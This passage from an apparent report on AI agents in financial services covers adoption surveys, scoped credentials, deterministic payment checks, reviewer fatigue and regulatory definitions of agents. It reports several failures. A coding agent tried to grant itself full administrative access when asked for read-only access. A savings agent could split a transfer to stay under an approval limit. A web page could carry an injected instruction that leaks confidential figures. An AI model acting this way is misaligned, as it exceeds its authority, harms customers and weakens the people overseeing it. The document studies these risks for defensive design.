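| Bank of England and FCA, 2026, as reported by DIGIT | 105 UK firms | No separate figure | 80% | 46% have systems that act within preset rules, 22% have agents that need approval for certain actions, 2% have broadly autonomous agents |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026 | 352 firms worldwide | 29% | 23% | No figure |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026, as reported by CIO Dive | Financial services firms | No separate figure | 62% | 93% of firms with agents give them autonomy |

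The UK survey is the most informative of these because it asked what agents could do. Berchem (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, reports that it was voluntary, stayed open until 31 July 2026 and included agentic AI in its scope. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full version, so the 2% with broadly autonomous agents is about two firms. DIGIT describes those agents as able to start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement, which would put them near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. The agents that need approval for certain actions, reported by 22% of firms, correspond roughly to level 4.

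The 46% are harder to classify because "executing actions within predefined rules" describes a limit on what a system may do without specifying the user's role. Such a system might be an agent that chooses its own steps within that limit, or something close to the fixed workflow for fraud alerts. The category does separate systems that act from systems that only advise.

Most of the write access that firms have granted to agents is probably to internal systems, so it doesn't follow that 46% of firms let agents change customers' accounts. The most common agents in the survey were for office productivity and coding, which might update a calendar or edit a program. Only 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, or 34% including those that planned to. Agents that execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes were rarer still, even counting planned use.

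The Cambridge survey, which ran from October 2025 to January 2026, separates pilots from regular use more clearly. It found that 52% of the firms surveyed were adopting agentic AI, but more than half of those were still running pilots. Fintechs (young technology-based financial firms) were ahead of traditional institutions mostly in pilots. Some 57% of fintechs were adopting agents, against 45% of traditional institutions, but the shares that had moved beyond a pilot were 25% and 23%.

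The survey didn't divide agents by access, and its definition counts databases among the tools an agent might call. A research assistant that only reads data would therefore count the same as an agent that makes payments. Participation was voluntary, the answers were self-assessments, and 37% of the firms had fewer than 50 employees, so the results provide little evidence about large banks in particular.

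The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported that 62% of firms have agents and that 93% of those firms give them autonomy. This implies that about 58% of all firms have autonomous agents, compared with 2% in the UK. Much of the gap could come from differing definitions of "autonomy". Up to 70% of the UK firms had agents or systems in one of the three categories that can act, so 58% would be unremarkable if the Alliance counted any system that takes some steps by itself, but very surprising if it counted only agents with broad autonomy.

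Companies that sell AI have an interest in making adoption look advanced. In a 2026 survey by the chipmaker Nvidia, cited by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 42% of financial institutions were "using or assessing" agents, but only 21% had deployed any. That is close to the 23% in the Cambridge survey. *Agents of Change* (2026), from the British technology trade body techUK, insists that the uses it documents, such as fraud detection in live contact centres, are production systems and not pilots. That may well be true of the chosen cases, but they can't show how common such systems are. A production system may also lack write access. For example, a fraud detector in a live contact centre may only warn the employee on the call.

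When firms grant AI more autonomy, they seem to do so for narrow tasks. Berchem's *An eye on AI in financial services* quotes the Cambridge survey on finance-specific products with enough regulatory rules and risk limits built in for firms to trust them with "higher autonomy in well-defined, repeatable tasks". Safin and Balta describe this trade-off.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater still don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report from November 2026. Yet banks and hedge funds have for decades used algorithms that send orders to exchanges without anyone approving each one. Those algorithms have a great deal of autonomy and can make changes that are very costly to undo, but they usually follow a strategy that people have specified and tested beforehand. The firms therefore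 seem more cautious about letting a model choose what to trade than about letting software place the order.

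## What an agent is permitted to do

What an agent can do, what its credentials allow and what its principal (the person or firm it acts for) has authorised can all differ. For example, some trading firms let software place orders but won't let a model choose the trades, whether or not it could.

The savings agent's model can write a transfer request for any account in the country, because an account number is only text. Its credentials, which the bank's systems accept as proof of identity, might work on every account in the customer's name, including one she shares with her sister. But she may have authorised only transfers into her own savings. Switching to a better model would make the agent more capable, and connecting it to the mortgage system would expand its access, but neither change would give it more authority.

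In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) defines a financial agent by its delegated authority over transactions, so even a simple script may count if it can spend from a digital wallet. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) adds that a bank must consider an agent's capability and also settle the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

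### How a bank grants authority

An agent needs its own identity, because if it uses an employee's login, the bank's records will show that the employee made the agent's transfers. Gong and colleagues propose a register that gives each running copy of an agent a permanent identifier, a stated purpose and a named person who is accountable for it. Firms have not settled on a common way to do this. In February 2026, NIST published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It covers how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The draft received over 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent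 Identity*).

The bank then issues credentials to that identity. A scoped credential works only for named operations on named systems, and an expiring one stops working at a set time. The savings agent might hold a credential that lets it read two balances and request transfers between the two accounts until the end of the month. Anyone who stole it could do much less damage than with an employee's password.

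Limits on amount, payee and frequency narrow an agent's authority further. Each covers a different risk. A cap on each payment doesn't prevent a hundred small ones, and neither a cap nor a frequency limit stops money going to the wrong person. In November 2026 the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

Banks separate the party that proposes a payment from the party that approves it, an old safeguard against fraud and mistakes. When an agent proposes the payment, the approver could be the customer, an employee or an independent program. A second copy of the same model reading the same documents would be a weak choice because it could easily make the same mistake.

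Finally, the bank must be able to revoke the agent's authority. This can be difficult because the bank may have to update several systems, and some approved payments may already be in progress. Short expiry times help. If each permission lasts 60 seconds, an unused one can remain valid for at most a minute after the revocation.

Whoever can change these limits has more power than the agent. Gong and colleagues suggest requiring extra approvers and a waiting period for any large increase. They add that this procedure proves only that the right people signed off on the increase, which may still be unwise.

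### Separating authority from inference

A model's output is probabilistic, so the same model may respond differently to small changes in what it reads. But a payment system must either approve or reject each payment. Gong and colleagues argue that a model's output should therefore never carry authority by itself. A bank can instruct the model to follow its policy, but the instruction cannot block a payment that violates the policy if the same model, or the orchestration software around it, also controls access to the money.

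In this design, the agent writes a proposal, called a financial action intent, in a fixed format. It lists the action, amount, recipient and payment route, along with the agent's identity and the mandate the agent relies on. A separate deterministic program compares the proposal with the mandate, the current policy, the state of the account and any approval the policy requires. It then returns either a refusal with a reason code or a signed digital permission, called a token.

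The token contains a hash of the proposal, so it fits only that exact request. The payment system makes its own check before it moves any money:

```
execute the request only if:
    the token is genuine, and
    the token's hash matches this request, and
    the token has not expired, and
    the token has not been used before
```

The same operation that accepts the request marks the token as used. The model can attach a reason for the payment, which may help an investigator later but does not affect the decision.

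Most of the ideas in Gong and colleagues' design are decades old. Security engineers have argued since the 1970s that every sensitive request should pass through a small checking program that nobody can bypass. Gong and colleagues say their work is new because it applies this principle to machine-written financial proposals and links each proposal to records an auditor can replay. They limit the design to checks that a programmer can write as exact rules.

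The test covered 12 scenarios each in corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Of these 48 scenarios, 36 involved unauthorised actions, eight were legitimate requests, and four involved a payment that went through for a service that never arrived. The separate program stopped all 36 unauthorised actions, while the orchestration software's checks missed 20 of them.

The 20 failures show why the position of a check matters. The orchestration software stopped 16 attempts, which involved excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. It missed outdated policies, injected instructions, repeated requests, and changes to the recipient or payment route. The recipient and route changes came after the software had finished checking and before the payment ran. The token closes that gap because the payment system compares the token with the request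 just before executing it.

The full design kept the jobs for the four undelivered services open for someone to resolve, while the simpler arrangements marked all four complete once the money had been sent. The full design also recorded all 13 items of evidence the researchers had specified, compared with seven for the orchestration checks and five with no independent check.

The researchers wrote the controls, the weaker alternatives and the attacks themselves, and they used no live model. They didn't test stolen keys, colluding employees, a compromised checking program, simultaneous requests, slow revocation or the manual route a bank would use if the checking program broke down. If it did break down, their design would refuse every request unless the bank had prepared a fallback with its own approvals and records. A hurried manual route could easily become the weakest part of the system.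 Only eight requests were legitimate, so the test provides little evidence of how often the design would block real customers.

### Three requests under a £1,000 limit

Suppose the bank lets the savings agent move up to £1,000 per transfer between the customer's own accounts without asking her. Larger transfers between those accounts need her approval. The agent may never pay a new payee, and only the customer can add one.

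| Request | Payee | Amount | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £800 to her savings account | Permitted | Within the limit | Passes |
| £2,500 to her savings account | Permitted | Over the limit | Waits for her approval |
| £900 to a new account at another bank | Not permitted | Within the limit | Refused |

The agent requests £800 in a month when the current account holds £2,300 and the customer has again asked to keep £1,500 there. The checking program confirms that the agent's identity is active, that the mandate hasn't expired, and that the payee and amount are within its terms. It then issues a token for £800 from CUR-1 to SAV-1, valid for 60 seconds. The payment system checks the token and moves the money. The transfer still needs its idempotency key so that a retry after a lost reply doesn't move the money twice.

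In the original example, the checking program holds the £2,500 request and sends the customer a message in the bank's app showing the amount, the two accounts and the balance that will remain. Ordinary code, not the model, fills in these details from the request. If she approves, the program repeats its checks and issues the token.

If her balance has fallen by then and the ledger rejects the transfer, the agent can propose £2,200 instead, but it has to ask her again because she approved a different amount.

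The agent requests the £900 payment because the customer also asked for a good interest rate, and it has found a better one elsewhere. The amount is allowed, but the payee isn't on her list, so the program rejects the request with a reason code and doesn't show an approval screen. The agent can tell her about the account, and she can open it and add it as a payee herself if she wants to.

The agent could get around these rules by splitting a transfer. While the £2,500 request is waiting, it could propose transfers of £1,000, £1,000 and £500, each of which would pass. It could do this without any bad intention, because splitting the amount is an effective way to finish the job. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an unexpected action in service of an assigned goal can create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot at the time. The bank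 could prevent this by capping the total the agent can move without approval at £1,000 in any 24 hours.

The lack of a firm limit on the total value of a group of orders has already caused trouble at a bank, with no AI agent involved. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field and created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system had a limit of $2 billion per order but no firm limit on the basket. The basket covered 349 stocks, so the average order, at about $1.3 billion, was under the per-order limit. The equivalent desk in New York had had a basket limit since 2013.

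### Permitted actions that are still mistakes

The £800 transfer passes every check even if the customer's rent of £1,600 is due the next morning. She asked to keep £1,500, and the agent did as she asked. A tighter rule, such as one that counts scheduled payments, could catch this case, but a bank can't write a rule for every way a transfer might be unwise.

Gong and colleagues accept that a policy can be wrong, out of date or discriminatory, and that a program that enforces it perfectly will repeat the fault every time. Some duties are also hard to check with a yes-or-no test beforehand. For example, judging whether a broker got its clients good prices requires comparing many trades afterwards. Gong and colleagues leave such questions to separate monitoring, but an agent can repeat a permitted mistake many times before anyone looks.

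Economists study a similar problem in principal-agent theory, where someone delegates work to a person who has different interests and knows more about the job. Employers can respond with bonuses, promotion or the threat of dismissal. A bank can't motivate software with these, so it has to rely more on limits and monitoring. But the agent still has more information than the person supervising it. It may have read two years of transactions before proposing a payment, while the person approving the payment sees one screen.

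Delegation to software can also involve several parties. Gong describes a firm that delegates to an agent, which then relies on a model supplier, a data provider or another agent. The firm has to establish that every step that mattered stayed within the original mandate. If the savings agent passed the job to a second agent, the second agent's limit should be no higher than the first's £1,000, and the two should share one daily total.

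### Credentials borrowed from employees

The quickest way to install an agent is often to run it under an employee's login. A fraud analyst's login may let her view every customer's records, block cards and issue refunds. An agent that summarises alerts for her only needs to read them, but under her login it can do everything she can. Its access then exceeds its authority, and the only safeguard may be a sentence in its instructions.

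Agents may also ask for more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company involving its coding agent, Claude Code. An employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. That single command would have granted write access to everything in the account, but an automated reviewer blocked it.

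Users widen permissions too. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written standing rules that let it run certain commands without asking. Many allowed any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing almost anything. Individual approvals can be just as broad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run `setup.py`, where approval authorises whatever code the file contains. The study attributed 105 of 290 incident reports partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 of them, users had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the approval request contained too little information.

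### How well people review an agent's requests

Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' actions comes from programming, where agents have been asking for permission longest. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

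Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and people protecting real accounts might take more care. But even a refusal rate several times higher than 13.6% could still be poor protection for a payment system. The automated reviewer is a model that missed 11% of the commands, so it would complement fixed limits on payments but couldn't replace them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

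People can also look carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants knew that the automatic tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed just 28 of the 71 faults that passed those tests. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A bank therefore can't judge the quality of a review by how confident the reviewer is. Time was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

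Financial firms had to decide what to permit before they had agents. When the Citigroup trader entered the $444 billion basket, the system produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* reports that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can. He overrode all the soft blocks without noticing his mistake. He then clicked "OK" on a second window, which showed a total of about $196 billion.

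The hard blocks had already stopped $248 billion of the basket. Later automatic controls suspended most of what remained, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The firm lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million. The trader was reviewing his own order, so the case offers little evidence about independent approval. It does allow a direct comparison between warnings he could dismiss and limits he couldn't.

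Adding approvers doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay Revlon's lenders $7.8 million in interest but accidentally paid off an $894 million loan, as Insurance Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) recounts. The bank's procedure required one employee to enter the payment, a second to check it and a third to approve it, according to Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough*. All three wrongly believed that filling in one field would keep the principal inside the bank, when the instructions required filling in three fields, BTW Media reports. The final warning didn't show the total or that the principal would leave the bank. Some lenders refused to return the money, and Citibank had to win an appeal to establish its right to recover about $500 million.

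Agents make review harder by producing more to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when requests arrive faster than people can examine them and reviewers start approving them by reflex. If an agent sends a bank 400 requests a day and each needs three minutes of review, reviewing them properly takes 20 hours of staff time a day.

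The obvious response to approval fatigue is to ask people less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours sending reviewers only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, and that both Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. A limit such as the £1,000 one partly does this by sorting actions by value. Asking about a whole plan may also work better than asking about each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste, but they suggest that people do read the plans.

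*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people with the expertise to judge the output. It also recommends excluding anyone who benefits from an approval and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on clearing 400 requests a day has an incentive not to spend three minutes on each.

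A bank could also test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a bad request that can't execute. This might make them more attentive too, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came between the obvious failure and the hidden fault.

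## Official definitions and the cases that fall between them

A bank can limit and review its agents only if it knows which of its systems are agents, and no major statute or treaty settles that. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, complained in its *Response to call for views* (2025) that agentic AI had no consistent definition, and asked for clear definitions so that firms could assess risks consistently. Public bodies have since published many definitions. Most agree about a savings agent that moves money, but they disagree about several systems that banks have used for years.

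### Eleven definitions compared

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven definitions or descriptions of agentic AI. Nine came from public bodies: the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the OECD and G7, NIST, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the governments of Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales. The other two came from an academic working paper and a press release by a private bank, the Bank of Singapore.

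Osmond and Jego wrote their own definition from the elements common to the documentation of six AI developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. They then checked the eleven texts against it and listed what each got wrong.

The AI Act, the OECD and NIST's 2023 risk framework have no separate category for agents and cover them under "AI system". The ICO and New Zealand describe agentic AI as systems that use tools to take actions. The EDPS and a European Commission report reserve the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together, while New South Wales and the Bank of Singapore emphasize learning from experience.

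Some of the survey's evidence is weak. Osmond and Jego criticise the Bank of Singapore for marketing language, but the standard they apply comes from companies that sell agents, and partly from those companies' promotional pages. For Singapore, they used a general AI framework from 2020 and concluded that it doesn't define agentic AI. But the government had launched a separate framework for agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), more than two months before the date on their paper. They also missed NIST's January 2026 request for information, which describes agents separately.

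### The four alleged errors

Osmond and Jego call their first error anthropomorphism. They object to words such as "reason", "decide" and "plan" because a language model only predicts the next token. They fear that these words lead regulators to govern a machine's imagined judgement instead of its permissions. The advice to focus on permissions is sound, but the words are mostly harmless. "Planning" can mean that a model writes out the steps of a task, which anyone can observe. Osmond and Jego use the word themselves when they define agents as "perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions".

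Osmond and Jego also read the ICO unfairly. They relied partly on a law firm's blog post, Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, and took a warning about purposes "being too wide" to mean that a system might widen its own purpose. In its own summary, the ICO is worried that organisations will set purposes "too broadly" so that they can allow for open-ended tasks. One of its key findings was that a system's design, including the tools and data it can access, affects how the law applies, which is very close to the point Osmond and Jego say the ICO overlooked.

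The second alleged error is to define agentic AI as a group of agents. Osmond and Jego are right that the number of agents is a poor measure of danger, since a single model with write access to a live database can do plenty of damage. But the EDPS also has a term for a single system, "AI agent". OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* makes the same distinction, using "AI agents" for individual systems and "agentic AI" for several that coordinate. This choice of names becomes a mistake only if someone writes a rule for "agentic AI" and forgets to cover single agents. A bank reading such a rule should check which meaning it uses.

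The third objection is to "levels" of autonomy. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent differs from a chatbot in kind, because a program runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. A system either has that loop or doesn't, but systems that have it can involve people to very different degrees, as the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues illustrates. For example, a bank can add an approval step to the savings agent without changing the loop. Osmond and Jego also warn that rules aimed at "Level 4 or 5" systems would not cover "Level 3" agents, which is hard to reconcile with calling levels a fallacy.

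The fourth alleged error has the strongest technical basis. New South Wales describes agents that adapt "continuously through learning", but in most deployed agents the model's internal parameters are fixed. The apparent learning is usually stored text that the software feeds back into the model's instructions. Osmond and Jego overreach, however, when they say that in such a case "the system has not changed at all". If the fraud agent's stored notes come to include "payments to holiday cottages are usually genuine", it may release payments in June that it would have referred in January. A bank that tested the agent in January would need to test it again, even though the model is the same.

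Osmond and Jego also object to the G7 directing its scrutiny at the "most advanced" foundation models. They argue that an advanced model that only writes text has no power to act, while an older one with write access to a database has a lot. That seems right. They also argue that the AI Act can't deal with agents because it depends on a system's "intended purpose", while an agent's intermediate steps are unforeseeable. This is only partly true. Nobody can predict the order in which the savings agent will call its three tools, but the bank can foresee every type of action the agent might take because the bank decided which ones to allow.

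### The EU AI Act and other European definitions

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The same definition therefore covers the 12% probability of default, the draft letter and the lowered credit limit in the missed-payments example.

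The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguishes recommendations from decisions by how much people are involved. A recommendation is a suggestion for a person to evaluate, such as a candidate to hire, but "if these recommendations are automatically applied, they become decisions." A decision produces an outcome without any human intervention. Whether an output is a recommendation or a decision therefore depends on what happens to it afterwards, not on the model that produced it. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no duties under the Act.

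The EU AI Act has no legal category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions cover them. It describes an agent as able to execute actions, such as function calls, that "may interact with or affect" its environment. Because the description includes "interact", a system that only looks things up could qualify as an agent.

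The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) uses a much looser test. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system "that uses language models to meet a goal". Read literally, that includes the letter-drafting assistant, whose goal is a good letter. In *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, the engineer Darous (2026) compared the European definitions and concluded more narrowly that agentic properties appear to come from a system's ability to act and change the state of its environment.

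### Britain's regulators and Singapore's framework

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators including the FCA, published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) on 31 March 2026, the same day as *Mind the Gap*. *The Future of Agentic AI* describes AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments". It adds that retrieving information doesn't by itself make a system an agent, because many assistants can search. Its definition includes systems without a language model, as long as they take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. The paper is for discussion and does not set policy, so a British bank can't treat its definition as the FCA's rule.

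Singapore's framework comes from a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), rather than the country's financial regulator. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which IMDA revised in May after comments from more than 60 companies, states that there is "no consensus on what defines an AI agent". It instead lists common features of agents, which plan, make decisions and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal. Its examples of action are searching the web and creating files.

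Like Safin and Balta, IMDA separates what an agent can do, which it calls the "action-space", from how freely the agent decides. The action-space depends on the agent's tools and permissions. IMDA lists write access and irreversible actions as factors that make a failure more severe, and autonomy as a factor that makes one more likely. This gives a bank clearer guidance than a single autonomy score. However, IMDA also calls the action-space "authority" and "capabilities", which a bank needs to keep apart.

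IMDA's document includes a worked example from Dayos, a company that automates office software. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to production systems. The scheme is practical, though Dayos may be too confident in calling every action in the first group reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can lock the account again but can't recover whatever the impostor has copied.

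The definitions rest on different features:

| Definition | Autonomy | Planning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's "AI system", as read by the European Commission | Yes | No | Not required, since content or a prediction is enough |
| "AI agent", as described by the European Commission | No | No | Yes, including calls that only "interact" with something |
| AEPD | No | No | No, only a language model and a goal |
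| OECD, for a single agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| DRCF | Yes | In its explanation | Yes, with a direct effect on the real world |
| IMDA | Yes | Yes | Yes, including a web search |
| NIST's 2026 request | Yes | Yes | Yes, with persistent changes outside the system |

"Action" appears in most rows, but its meaning varies. IMDA counts a web search as an action, but a search wouldn't meet NIST's test. The working definition used for the savings agent is closest to NIST's.

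### A research agent that can only read

Suppose an analyst at an investment bank asks an AI system to assess a company's debts. The system plans its own searches, reads filings and news, checks the bank's internal credit files and writes a ten-page report, but it has no write access to anything.

This is a generative system under the working definition, even though it plans, because nothing changes until the analyst uses the report. NIST's request would also leave it out. IMDA and the AEPD would count it as an agent. The DRCF's text is harder to apply because the system does much more than retrieve information but has no direct effect on the real world.

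The label "generative" helps a bank judge whether a system could alter an account, but it is a poor guide to confidentiality. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* points out that each call to an outside service is in effect a partial export of data. A search tool that the bank's engineers have labelled read-only could therefore still leak confidential data. If the bank is secretly advising on a takeover, a search for the target's name along with the phrase "bridge loan" could reveal the deal. A web page could also contain a prompt injection telling the model to include figures from the credit files in its next search.

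A bank may also mislabel an agent as read-only. IMDA notes that an agent with a computer and browser can do whatever a person could do with them. A research agent that browses the web under an analyst's login can fill in forms and press buttons, so the bank can't call it read-only just because it was told only to read.

### A payment that a clerk releases with one click

An agent reads a supplier's invoice for £18,400, finds the matching order and enters a draft payment in the bank's system. A clerk sees the draft and clicks "release".

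The agent creates the draft as a new record in the bank's system, so it has write access and is agentic under the working definition. If it produced a file for the clerk to upload, it would be generative, though the clerk's job would be almost the same. Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, the draft is a recommendation in either case, because a person evaluates it before it takes effect. IMDA would describe the agent as one that proposes while a human operates.

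When an AI system drafts a payment and a clerk clicks to approve it, labelling the system "generative" or "agentic" doesn't help much in judging the risk. The risk depends on whether the money can move without that click, which the bank should check. Some payment systems might release drafts automatically at five o'clock unless someone objects. If the clerk were off sick, the payment would then go out without anyone reviewing it, and the system's recommendation would in effect be the decision.

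If the clerk's click is necessary, the bank still has to find out whether the clerk is deciding anything. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. A clerk who releases 300 drafts a day, spends four seconds on each and hasn't rejected one since March is probably not checking invoices. The bank can use these figures to detect careless reviews, but not to prove that a review was careful.

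### A credit score that triggers an automatic refusal

A customer applies for a £5,000 loan. A model estimates her risk of default, and ordinary software refuses the application a second later because the estimate is above the bank's threshold.

The scoring model isn't an agent under the working definition, because it only produces a score. Yet no person decided to refuse this customer. The Commission's reading is better here, because it treats the score as a decision once software applies it automatically. The model and that software together might well also meet the DRCF's test of taking in data, deciding and acting.

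A system that isn't an agent can therefore still make decisions without a person. Banks were refusing loans automatically long before they had agents, and the OCC judges a model's risk largely by the consequences of relying on it, whatever it is called.

The guidelines on the AI Act's definition seem to exclude logistic regression, an old statistical method that many credit scorecards use, on the ground that it doesn't go beyond "basic data processing". If so, a refusal based on one of these scorecards may not count as coming from an AI system, even though an identical refusal based on a neural network would, and the customer would have no way to tell which had been used.

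### A trading algorithm with fixed rules

A trading firm's program sells 2,000 shares whenever a stock falls 3% below its average price for the day. People wrote all of its rules, and it sends orders without approval.

The working definition excludes this program because it isn't AI. The AI Act also excludes systems based on rules defined solely by people. The DRCF would probably include it, since its paper covers the full range of algorithmic systems. IMDA recognises that agents can run on deterministic rules, but its framework covers only those built on generative models.

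Excluding the program makes sense for guidance on prompt injection or invented facts, because a program that follows fixed rules has neither problem. But the exclusion does not mean the program is safe. Ordinary trading software can lose large sums before anyone stops it, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012.

IMDA observes that most agents in companies combine deterministic rules with some autonomy. If a language model reads the news each morning and changes the 3% threshold to 1%, the firm can no longer say that people wrote every rule. The order-sending code may not have changed in years, but a model's output now determines when it sells.

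### Generated code that goes live by itself

A bank asks a coding model to correct how its software rounds interest. The model writes the change. A deployment program then runs some tests and, if they pass, installs the new code in production.

On a literal reading, the model has only produced content, which "another program" uses, but the same is true of the savings agent's transfer request. Whether the system counts as an agent depends on where the bank draws its boundary. If the boundary includes only the model, nothing is ever an agent. It makes more sense to include everything that runs before a person next has a chance to decide, which here includes the deployment program.

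If the boundary is there, this system changes the production environment without an intervening decision. It is clearly an agent if the model reads the test results, revises its code and tries again. If the model writes the code only once, the system looks more like the automatic loan refusal, with one output and one fixed consequence. The bank needs much the same safeguards either way, because a rounding error could reach every savings account overnight. Dayos classed production deployments as too risky for its agent.

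This case shows a weakness in the working definition. The phrase "a person or another program must use" works only if somebody chooses to run the other program.

### A chatbot whose false answer costs a customer money

A customer asks her bank's chatbot whether she will pay a fee for repaying her mortgage early. It replies that she won't. She repays the loan and the bank charges her £3,600.

Under nearly every definition, this chatbot is generative, because it produced a statement and the customer decided what to do. Darous adds that people commonly use "conversational agent" for even the simplest chatbots, so the word "agent" in a product's name doesn't show that it can take action. The AI Act's transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, don't depend on this distinction, since they cover systems that interact with people or generate content.

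The classification is correct but not very reassuring. Although the mortgage customer made a decision between the output and the harm, she based it on false information from the bank and had no easy way to check it. Her decision was therefore not a safeguard, unlike that of a credit officer who can compare a draft letter with the account. When a firm relies on a person to catch mistakes, that person needs both the information to spot them and a reason to look.

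### A matter of degree, and harm from words

These cases support the objection that generative and agentic systems differ only by degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose grading agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. A system could move up any of them a little at a time, with no natural point at which to start calling it an agent.

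The boundary also doesn't show which systems can do more harm. If the chatbot gave the same wrong answer to 2,000 borrowers, it would cost them £7.2 million. An agent that can move at most £10 a day between one customer's own accounts is much less dangerous, even though only the agent can move money. A regulator that reviewed every agent closely and every chatbot lightly would sometimes give the more dangerous system less scrutiny.

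Both points are right, but the distinction is still useful. It rests partly on whether a system has write access and whether someone has to decide before its output takes effect, and people can check both even when they disagree about autonomy.

To check write access, a bank can list the agent's credentials and then try actions they don't permit. IMDA recommends such tests before deployment to make sure the restrictions hold. For the invoice agent, the bank could enter a draft on a test system, withhold the clerk's approval and see whether the payment goes out anyway. Osmond and Jego similarly argue for checking permissions and access controls, because an auditor can examine them.

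Autonomy is less definite, even when everyone agrees on a scale and on who the user is. An instruction to use "best judgement" gives a system discretion that can't be measured.

A bank can also use the two facts to work out where it can still stop a mistake. If a person has to release the payment, the bank can improve the review at that step. If the agent's request goes straight through, any check has to come before the request or inside the payment system, because it may be too late to stop the payment afterwards. This applies even to small payments and to agents with little autonomy.

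One limit of the checks is that an agent's write access is hard to list when it can run its own code or use a browser, because its possible actions no longer come from a short list of tools.

The checks also miss some of the things that can go wrong with a system that only reads. The AEPD suggests another feature-based test for these, the "Rule of 2", which Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* describes. Under this rule, a system should never combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and autonomous action. The debt-research system already has the first two because it reads the open web and the bank's credit files. If it can also send its own queries to outside websites, the bank has good reason to treat those queries as actions and control them, even though the system can't change any accounts.

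## Why errors and attacks cost more when a system can act

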